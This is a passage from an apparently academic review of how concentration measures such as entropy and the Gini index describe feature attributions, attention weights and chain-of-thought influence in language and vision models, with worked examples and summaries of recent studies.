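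LIME and Integrated Gradients are the exceptions. In this benchmark, LIME fitted its linear approximation with a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty tends to set small weights to exactly zero, so it can make an explanation concentrated even if the model's use of its inputs is not. Integrated Gradients spread influence across whole documents but was still among the four most faithful methods.

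The simple gradient methods, including guided backpropagation, ranked low on most measures. Discarding negative gradients therefore gave guided backpropagation no general advantage in concentration or faithfulness on these documents.

The first three complexity measures use only the scores, and their rankings of the methods correlated moderately with one another, at about 0.54 to 0.66. Effective complexity also requires running the model, and its rankings correlated only very weakly with those from entropy and the Gini index. Concentrated scores were therefore weak evidence that a method's top few inputs were enough to keep the output steady.

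The overlap at the top should be interpreted with some caution because many differences between methods were not statistically significant. The researchers correlated the measures only within each group, so they don't report a correlation between entropy and faithfulness. The complexity ranking also combines four measures. Across methods, the complexity and faithfulness rankings partly agreed, with clear exceptions in both directions. Mesgari and colleagues found no consistent correlation between spatial compactness and results on a faithfulness test.

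#### Tokens, pairs of tokens and spans

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared types of explanation rather than only methods. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints the study. It tested BERT and BART, two language models that predate current chatbots, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another and on checking a claim against evidence.

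The first type of explanation scores single tokens. The second scores pairs of tokens, one from each part of the input, such as a word in the claim and a word in the evidence. The third scores pairs of spans, which are runs of neighbouring tokens. Sun and colleagues produced each type with three attribution techniques, across 12 combinations of technique, model and task.

A pair of spans contains more words than a single token, so comparing the top three explanations of each type would be unfair. The researchers counted the distinct tokens in the top span explanations and used the same number for the other types. They also used the same number of scores when calculating entropy. They measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency by whether the predicted label changed, not by how far its probability fell.

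Single-token and span explanations had similar entropy but did well on different tests, so entropy didn't predict which type would do better on either. Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in 7 of the 12 combinations, and spans in none. Spans had the best sufficiency in 7, and single tokens in 3. Sun and colleagues suggest that spans include surrounding words that don't contribute directly to the prediction but make the remaining text more meaningful to the model.

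Pairs of tokens had the highest entropy of the three types, but in the remaining 5 combinations they were also the most faithful as measured by comprehensiveness. Low entropy and faithfulness partly agreed for BERT, where attention gave the lowest entropy for all three types and the best comprehensiveness for single-token explanations. Across the whole study, entropy and faithfulness varied largely independently.

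### Error at a fixed number of inputs

Comparing explanations of the same length avoids rewarding an explanation just for being short. Koriche and colleagues do this by setting a limit of k inputs and looking for the explanation with the lowest error within it. For a classifier, the error is the probability that a random case matches the original on all the selected inputs but receives a different label.

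They give the example of a loan application. Guaranteeing approval might require fixing six facts about the applicant, including income, debt, citizenship and length of employment. If the explanation can use only two facts, it might be "income of at least $65,000 and debt of at most 30% of income". If 2% of applicants who meet both conditions are refused, the explanation's error is 0.02. The shorter explanation is easier to use, and the reader knows how often it fails.

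We can calculate how the error depends on length for a model that treats ten conditions equally. Suppose it approves anyone who meets at least five of them, and the applicant meets all ten. We fix k of the conditions and let each of the others be true or false with equal probability:

| Conditions in the explanation | Probability of a different decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 6% |
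| 4 | 2% |
| 5 | 0% |

Each explanation gives equal weight to its k conditions, so its effective number is k. The explanation with one condition has the lowest entropy and the highest error. More generally, lowering the limit on the number of conditions can make an explanation easier to read, but it can't reduce the lowest achievable error, because every explanation that meets the lower limit also meets the higher one.

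The table also shows why short explanations sometimes work well for labels. Four conditions almost guarantee approval, even though all ten have equal weight. They would explain the applicant's total score of 10 much less well, because each condition left out accounts for one point.

For numerical outputs, Koriche and colleagues use a linear explanation with at most k non-zero weights and require its contributions to add up to the prediction. In one example, low debt lowers an applicant's interest rate by 3 percentage points and a short credit history raises it by 11, which gives a rate of 8%. Up to a constant, the error is the expected squared difference between this prediction and the model's output for cases with the same weighted sum.

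For neural networks, finding the explanation with the lowest error is computationally very hard. The researchers therefore minimise a simpler quantity, fidelity error, which measures how far the linear explanation is from the model on nearby cases. They prove that the original error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the fidelity error. A larger σ keeps the sampled cases closer to the one being explained. With k = 2, the multiplier is 4 for σ = 0 and about 1.1 for σ = 3.

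In experiments by Koriche and colleagues, both of their search methods consistently had a lower original error than LIME, although all three kept to the same limit on the number of inputs. LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error, which they attribute to its freedom to give the wrong output for the case it is explaining. Another method, MAPLE, regularly exceeded the limit. Because the limit was the same by design, these results don't show whether more concentrated explanations are more faithful, but they do show that the faithfulness of a short explanation can depend on how a method chooses it.

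### Short explanations as an aid to readers

The case that concentrated explanations are easier for readers to understand is stronger than the case that they are more faithful. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people can hold about seven separate pieces of information in short-term memory but can usually handle only four or five that interact. They also cite user studies by Narayanan, Lage and their colleagues in support of concise explanations.

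These findings concern what people can understand, but a person can understand (10, 0, ..., 0) immediately and still be wrong about the ten-input model. A study that measures only whether participants found an explanation clear, or how quickly they used it, wouldn't reveal the error. It would need to test whether they could predict what the model does when an input changes.

Sun and colleagues ran an automated version of such a test. They trained a second model to predict the first model's outputs, with and without explanations, and measured the difference in accuracy. Span explanations helped most in 9 of the 12 combinations, by up to 7.9 points on a 100-point scale. Single-token explanations had similar entropy but usually helped less, so concentration doesn't account for the advantage. The researchers cite earlier work in which similar automated results correlated with human ones, but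 acknowledge that studies with people have produced conflicting results.

Entropy is also an imperfect measure of what readers find simple. "Each of the ten conditions is worth one point" is a short and accurate explanation, even though equal scores have the highest possible entropy.

How much an explanation should leave out depends on which mistakes matter. Subhash and colleagues describe two cases. A loan applicant needs every listed factor to make a difference if changed, while a scientist may accept some irrelevant inputs, which an expert can discard. A short list suits the applicant if its entries are correct, but it could omit inputs the scientist wants to find.

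One way to give readers a short explanation without mistaking brevity for faithfulness is to test the full attribution vector first and then shorten it. The short version can then state how much it omits. For the ten-input model, a list of three inputs would include their top-3 share of 0.3, so readers would know that the other seven inputs account for 70% of the influence.

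## What size and spread reveal about the model itself

When two attribution methods give different entropies for the same prediction, the difference comes from the methods, because the model is the same. But if we apply one method to two models, or to two positions in one model's output, a difference in size or spread may come from the models or positions.

Suppose two models assess the same loan applicant. Integrated Gradients, with the same baseline, gives A = (8, 1, 1, 0) for one and C = (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) for the other. We need to check that nothing else differs between the two calculations before concluding that the first model relies mainly on one fact about the applicant and the second relies equally on four.

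Both models need the same inputs, divided in the same way, because splitting an input into parts raises entropy. This is easy to arrange for loan applications but harder for language models, which often split the same sentence into different tokens. Researchers therefore have to convert the token scores into scores for words or characters before comparing them.

When comparing models, we also have to explain the same output for each. Suppose a classifier's score for "cat" is x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 and its score for "dog" is x_2 + x_3 + x_4, with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. Explaining the "cat" score gives (1, 1, 1, 1), with an effective number of 4. Explaining the "cat" score minus the "dog" score gives (1, 0, 0, 0), with an effective number of 1. Two identical models would seem very different if we explained the "cat" score for one and the difference in scores for the other.

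Noise is the hardest of these to control, because the same method can make larger errors on one model than on another. For example, a model with 100 inputs whose correct scores are 8, 1, 1 and 97 zeros has an effective number of 1.89. If the method adds an error of 0.01 to each of the 97 zeros, the effective number rises to 3.6, and if the error is 0.1, it rises to 26. One check is to repeat the calculation with different random samples or baselines and see whether the gap between the models is larger than the variation between runs.

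If there are many inputs and their scores are pure noise, drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the effective number is about 75% of the number of inputs and the Gini index is about 0.41. An explanation with values close to these might contain very little information about the model, although informative scores can also happen to have this spread.

### Attention entropy

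Many studies of language models measure the spread of attention weights rather than of attribution scores, because the model already calculates the weights. For each token, a component called an attention head assigns a weight to every token up to and including that one. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The head uses them to average one vector per token, and adds the result to the model's representation of the current token. Attention entropy is the Shannon entropy of these weights.

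Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, average the weights over all the heads in one layer and then calculate two versions:

raw attention entropy = −Σ a_j ln a_j

normalised attention entropy = raw attention entropy / ln N

Here a_j is the average weight on position j, and N is the number of positions the model can attend to. They use the normalised version by default because raw entropy grows with the length of the context. A layer that attends equally to all positions has a raw entropy of 2.30 with 10 positions and 6.91 with 1,000. A rise in raw entropy over the course of a text may therefore reflect only the text's length.

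Averaging over heads first can also raise both versions, just as averaging shares over examples can raise their entropy.

An attention weight alone does not measure a token's influence, because the token's effect also depends on the vector that the weight multiplies. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and their vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 10. The first contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the second one of length 1, so the token with 90% of the attention accounts for about 8% of the total of the two lengths. Later layers may cancel what the head added or make no use of it. Earlier layers may also have copied information from one token's position to another's, so it can reach the output by other routes.

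In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) measured how closely attention and influence agree in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They calculated attention by multiplying each weight by the length of the vector that the head adds from that token, averaging over positions in the text, and summing over heads. They used gradients to estimate influence, defined as how strongly a small change in a token's embedding would alter the logits at that position and all later ones.

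Over 85 documents, the rank correlation between attention and influence averaged 0.635 after removing the effect of a token's position in the document. This measure of attention includes the lengths of the vectors. With plain attention weights, which leave them out, the correlation fell to 0.534. When attention on one document was compared with influence on another, the correlation was only 0.022, so the agreement depends on the text.

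A correlation of 0.635 means that the ranks on one measure account for about 40% of the variation in the ranks on the other. Some of the remaining difference may come from error in the influence values, which the researchers estimated from a random sample of positions. Gradients also miss some kinds of influence, so attention isn't necessarily wrong where the two differ.

Another possible cause is cancellation between heads. If two heads add equal and opposite vectors from the same token, the attention measure counts both even though their combined effect is zero. Maiorca and colleagues found little systematic cancellation. In four finished models, the combined effect was at most 17% smaller than it would be if the heads acted in unrelated directions.

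Even a perfect rank correlation wouldn't allow us to use attention entropy in place of attribution entropy. The shares (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) and (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) have the same order, but their effective numbers are 1.5 and 3.0.

The same study shows why comparisons between models need to use the same texts. Across 67 models and 850 documents, the attention one model gave to each part of a document correlated at 0.87 on average with the consensus of the other models. So the text largely determines which tokens receive attention, while the division of the total among heads depends much more on the model. Each model's profile over its heads correlated at 0.99 between two halves of the document collection, but profiles from different architectures correlated at 0.37. Both figures use heads grouped by depth, since the heads of different models don't correspond one to one.

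#### Low attention entropy as a product of training

A model may also concentrate its attention because of how it learned, even if the task doesn't require it. A common example is an attention sink, a token (often the first) that receives much of the attention regardless of the text's content.

Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, study a simplified attention head whose output is

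s_1 v_1 + ... + s_p v_p

where the weights s_i come from a softmax and training adjusts both the weights and the vectors v_i. The loss depends only on this sum. A head could therefore reach the same output by spreading its weight evenly over vectors with the right average, or by putting all its weight on one suitable vector.

They prove that, for a binary classification task with logistic loss, training leads to the second solution. The proof assumes infinitely small training steps and equal weights at the start. A vector that is slightly more useful than the weighted average gains weight. Because it has more weight, training then changes it faster, which makes it more useful still. The ratio of any other weight s_j to the largest weight s_0 satisfies

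s_j / s_0 ≤ 1 / (1 + (δ/p) × Γ(t))

where δ is the smallest initial gap in usefulness between two vectors, and Γ(t) grows roughly like the logarithm of the training time t. The ratio therefore goes to zero, though possibly very slowly.

In this simplified setting, a head that trains for longer has lower entropy even if the task never changes. Real models have many interacting heads and finite training steps, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them. But Varre and colleagues trained small transformers on a task that requires copying a pattern from earlier in a sequence, and an attention sink appeared with softmax attention but not with sigmoid or linear attention, both trained without extra normalisation. A difference in attention entropy between two models could therefore come from their architecture or training time rather than from how much of the text they need.

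### Size and spread in written reasoning

Some language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Wei and colleagues measured how each part of this text depends on what came before it. They split the prompt into sentences or lines and the output into paragraphs, all called units. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one unit at a time and records how much each later unit's log probability per token falls. The scores form a table in which each output unit has a column, an attribution vector over all the earlier units.

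With S units in the prompt and T in the output, they summarise the size of the scores by their density:

score density = sum of all absolute scores / (S × T + T(T − 1)/2)

The denominator is the number of pairs in which an earlier unit could influence a later output unit. For spread, they calculate the normalised entropy of each column. The output unit at position t has S + t − 1 units before it, so they divide that column's entropy by ln(S + t − 1).

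They applied both measures to four open models on five sets of questions. GSM8K and MATH500 contain mathematics problems, MMLU-Pro and GPQA contain exam questions on many subjects or in the sciences, and ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles. The average densities were:

| Dataset | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B | DS-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.226 | 0.210 | 0.074 | 0.047 |
| MATH500 | 0.090 | 0.082 | 0.052 | 0.028 |
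| MMLU-Pro | 0.101 | 0.079 | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| ZebraLogic | 0.064 | 0.046 | 0.053 | 0.029 |
| GPQA | 0.051 | 0.032 | 0.020 | 0.015 |

With natural logarithms, a score of 0.21 means that removing one unit changes the typical probability of a later unit's tokens by a factor of about 1.23. On GSM8K, the density for DS-Qwen-14B is almost five times that for DS-Qwen3-8B.

This doesn't show that individual steps matter five times as much to DS-Qwen-14B, because Wei and colleagues point out that density is generally lower when the output has more units, and DS-Qwen3-8B writes the longest chains. Length alone could lower the density. Suppose every output unit depends only on the one just before it, with a score of 1. Ignoring the prompt, the density is 2/T, which is 0.2 for 10 units and 0.02 for 100. Each step matters just as much in the longer chain, but there are many more distant pairs with scores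 of zero.

Comparing pairs of steps that are the same distance apart removes most of this effect. In all four models, influence fell rapidly over the first few steps and then levelled off. The curves for Qwen3-8B and DS-Qwen3-8B still tended to be lower than the other two, so length may not explain the whole difference in density.

Averages by position can mislead similarly. When the researchers averaged each step's influence over all later units, it often seemed to rise steeply towards the end of the reasoning. They attribute this to the averaging, because an early step's influence is averaged over many distant units and a late step's over only a few nearby ones. After they gave more weight to nearby units, influence was roughly constant through the middle of the chain. Towards the end, it fell for DS-Llama-8B and DS-Qwen-14B on the mathematics problems but rose on the other datasets.

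#### Which steps have dispersed scores

DS-Qwen3-8B generally had the highest normalised entropy, followed by Qwen3-8B. These models also had the lowest densities overall, so their scores were smaller and more evenly spread. This could mean that each step draws a little on many earlier ones. But deleting any paragraph may slightly disturb the text after it, and if the real dependencies are weak, these disturbances make up more of the total and raise the entropy.

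The scores for DS-Qwen3-8B do contain some signal, however. Wei and colleagues removed the highest-ranked units, up to 20% of those available, and measured the fall in log probability as an area under the curve. On GSM8K, AttriCoT's ranking scored 139 for this model, while the model's own ranking scored about 61. The test favors AttriCoT because both remove text, but a ranking based on noise would be unlikely to score so well.

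They also tried a method that needs less compute, which sets attention weights to zero in one layer and estimates the effect on the output. It scored 66 for DS-Qwen3-8B and 107 for DS-Llama-8B, where AttriCoT scored 231. Changing attention in a single layer was therefore a poor substitute for removing the text.

Models may also differ in the size of their units. To limit computation, the researchers merged neighbouring steps whenever a chain had more than 100, so models that write longer chains may have larger units. This grouping affects both density and entropy.

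Entropy also depended on the task and the position in the output. On the mathematics problems and logic puzzles, it started high and quickly dropped, which didn't happen on MMLU-Pro or GPQA. It then tended to rise gradually or stay level, except in three of the models on GSM8K, before falling sharply at the end. On ZebraLogic, it rose to a peak before this final fall.

If normalised entropy stays level as the number of earlier units grows, the effective number of units that influence each step also grows. At a normalised entropy of 0.8, for example, the effective number is about 11 with 20 earlier units and about 40 with 100. In the middle of the reasoning, new steps therefore seem to depend on more and more of the earlier text.

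The drop near the end of the output is better evidence of a real change than the differences between models are, because the model, question and method stay the same. The number of earlier units barely changes from one late position to the next, so normalisation can't cause a sharp drop. The content does change, since the last units usually give the final answer. A sentence that restates a result may depend mainly on the few earlier units that contain that result, but this explanation is untested.

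The prompt's share of the influence also changed with position. Wei and colleagues divided the average score of the prompt units by the average score of all earlier units. This ratio was high at the start, fell as the reasoning developed, and peaked again about 50% to 80% of the way through. They suggest the models return to the question to check an answer they have already reached. Column entropy alone wouldn't reveal this pattern, because it is the same whether the influential units are in the prompt or in the reasoning.

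### Adversarial training

Adversarial training slightly changes each training example in the way that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the altered version. Chalasani and colleagues reported in 2018 that this makes attributions more concentrated, as measured by the Gini index.

A linear model shows why. Suppose F = w_1 x_1 + ... + w_d x_d should be high, and an adversary can change each input by up to ε. The worst change lowers the output by

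ε × (|w_1| + ... + |w_d|)

Every weight therefore carries a penalty proportional to its size. If ε is 0.1 and an input has an average value of 1 for examples of this class, a weight of w adds w to the output and the adversary can subtract only 0.1w. If the average value is 0.05, the weight adds 0.05w and the adversary can subtract 0.1w, so the model does better without it. Training shrinks such weights towards zero. With a baseline of zero, the Integrated Gradients score is w_i x_i, so the scores of weakly useful inputs shrink as well, and the lower entropy in this case reflects a real change in the model.

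In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) compared standard and adversarially trained versions of CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. For each version, they trained a linear decoder to predict a photograph's vector from a brain scan of someone looking at it. They then covered parts of the photograph with squares 3 to 65 pixels wide and recorded how much the similarity between the predicted and actual vectors fell.

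The adversarially trained versions used two training methods, TeCoA and FARE, each at a weaker setting (2) and a stronger one (4). For one participant, the results were:

| Version | Mean normalised entropy | Mean Gini index | Range of Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 0.991 | 0.233 | 0.078–0.420 |
| TeCoA-2 | 0.989 | 0.236 | 0.052–0.589 |
| TeCoA-4 | 0.988 | 0.247 | 0.050–0.628 |
| FARE-2 | 0.989 | 0.252 | 0.056–0.559 |
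| FARE-4 | 0.987 | 0.265 | 0.050–0.612 |

The averages differ only slightly, in the direction the earlier result predicts. On a 224 by 224 pixel map, normalised entropies of 0.991 and 0.987 would correspond to effective numbers of about 91% and 87% of the pixels. For another participant, TeCoA-2 had a slightly lower average Gini index than standard CLIP. The range across photographs is wider for every adversarially trained version, so their heatmaps are more concentrated for some photographs and less for others.

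The method itself may keep the entropy high. Large overlapping squares spread each region's effect over its neighbours. Occlusion can give negative scores, but the formula for the shares doesn't take absolute values, so the maps must be non-negative before the shares are calculated. If the researchers did this by adding a constant to every score, that would also have made the shares more equal.

Bok and colleagues found a clearer difference when they made the maps coarser by keeping only the highest score in each block of pixels. As the blocks grew, entropy stayed fairly stable for standard CLIP but fell steadily for the adversarially trained versions. Keeping only the highest scores can distort each block's share of the total, so they repeated the test with block averages and found a similar contrast. For blocks of equal size, averages give the same shares as totals, so this version directly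 measures how influence divides among regions. The results suggest that the models differ in how scores are arranged over larger areas, which pixel-level entropy can't detect.

The influential pixels were also in different places. For the first participant, the top 1% of pixels for standard CLIP overlapped with those for each of the other versions by 0.04 to 0.08 (the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either). For the top 20%, the overlap was 0.23 to 0.30. Random sets would overlap by about 0.005 and 0.11, so the agreement was low but better than chance.

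Decoders for the adversarially trained versions were better at identifying which photograph a person had seen. Across eight participants, decoders for FARE-4 ranked the correct photograph first 33% of the time on average, compared with 20% for standard CLIP. This doesn't show that more concentrated attributions caused the improvement. Each version has its own vector space and decoder, so the heatmaps don't explain exactly the same output for each. In some examples, the researchers noticed that the standard version gave weight to the background, but they found no clear statistical evidence that it did so more often.

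### Which layers change and which layers matter

Entropy can also describe how a quantity is distributed across a network's layers. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* applies it to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a particular task. The researchers fine-tuned four language models on sentiment classification, translation and question answering, then calculated two values for each layer.

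The first value is the change in attention. For each head, the researchers calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attention weights before and after fine-tuning, then averaged over texts, positions and heads. The second value is causal importance in the fine-tuned model. They masked key words in the input and used gradients to estimate how much each internal connection contributed to the difference in the output. They kept the 400 highest-scoring connections and added these up by layer.

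Normalised entropy over the layers was between 0.40 and 0.74 for causal importance, and it was higher for the change in attention in every model and task. In a 12-layer model, that range corresponds to an effective number of 2.7 to 6.3 layers. Fine-tuning thus seemed to change attention across much of the network, while the important connections were in fewer layers.

Part of this gap could come from counting only the top 400 connections, because the attention values have no such cut-off. Suppose a network has four layers of ten connections each, and every connection has an importance of 1.1 in the first layer and 1 in the others. Over all 40 connections, the normalised entropy is 0.999. If we keep only the top ten, all ten are in the first layer and the entropy is 0.

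Experiments support the cut-off of 400 connections. Keeping only the top 400 preserved at least 90% of the model's original performance. When the researchers replaced the signals in these connections with signals from the masked input, performance fell by 79–86%. Doing the same to 400 random connections lowered it by 44–67%. The selected connections are therefore especially important, but others matter too.

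Entropy alone can't show whether the layers that change most are also the most important, because two sets of values can have the same entropy but peak in different layers. The researchers compared the layers directly and report that the amount a layer's attention changed was only weakly related to its importance in the fine-tuned model.

The change was also larger in the smaller model. The average divergence was roughly 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and below about 1 in Llama-2-7B. The researchers suggest that larger models already have useful features and need less adjustment. But the smaller model made two or three passes through the training data, depending on the task, and the larger one made only one or two, so the amount of training could explain some of the difference.

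### Concentration as a signal for decisions

Some systems use concentration to decide what to do next. Evidence for this use has to show that concentration improves those decisions, even if it doesn't describe the model's reasoning accurately, as an explanation would have to.

TriGuard includes attribution entropy in a set of safety tests for classifiers. High entropy would be a useful warning if it predicted failures that accuracy and output probabilities miss. DioR uses an entropy signal to help decide when a language model should retrieve documents. That signal would be worth using if it improved answers more than a simpler trigger, such as the model's uncertainty about the next token. Better answers from the complete system can't show this, because other parts of the system may be responsible.

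Li and colleagues tested attention entropy as a signal for training. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. They ranked the tokens in each response by normalised attention entropy and trained on selected tokens only. The average scores on four mathematics benchmarks were:

| Tokens used in training | Average score |
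|---|---|
| All tokens | 34.4 |
| A random 20% | 33.7 |
| The 20% with the lowest attention entropy | 31.7 |
| The 20% with the highest attention entropy | 22.1 |
| All tokens, weighted by attention entropy | 37.2–37.4 |

Five of the eight runs that trained on only the highest-entropy tokens collapsed. The other three averaged 35.8, but this is hard to compare with the rest of the results because it excludes the collapsed runs. In the last row, training emphasised low-entropy tokens at first and gradually shifted towards high-entropy ones. The range covers three choices of the layer that supplied the attention weights.

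The random 20% is an important control because it shows that using fewer tokens does little harm by itself. Attention entropy was only weakly related to the model's uncertainty about the next token, with a correlation of −0.19 over about 98,000 tokens. The experiment therefore supports using attention entropy to weight tokens in this training setup. It doesn't show that the tokens receiving attention caused the output. Li and colleagues treat attention entropy as a description of how widely attention is spread, not as an estimate of importance.

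TAME, published in September 2026, scores the tokens in training data. The scores are concentrated, with a Gini index of 0.71, the value we would get if 29% of the tokens shared all the influence equally and the rest had none. Normally distributed noise would give a much lower index, 0.41, but noise with occasional extreme values could also give a high one, so concentration alone doesn't show that the top tokens matter. TAME tests whether they do by masking them. To interpret the effect, we would compare it with the effect of masking the same number of random tokens, since removing any training data may change the model.
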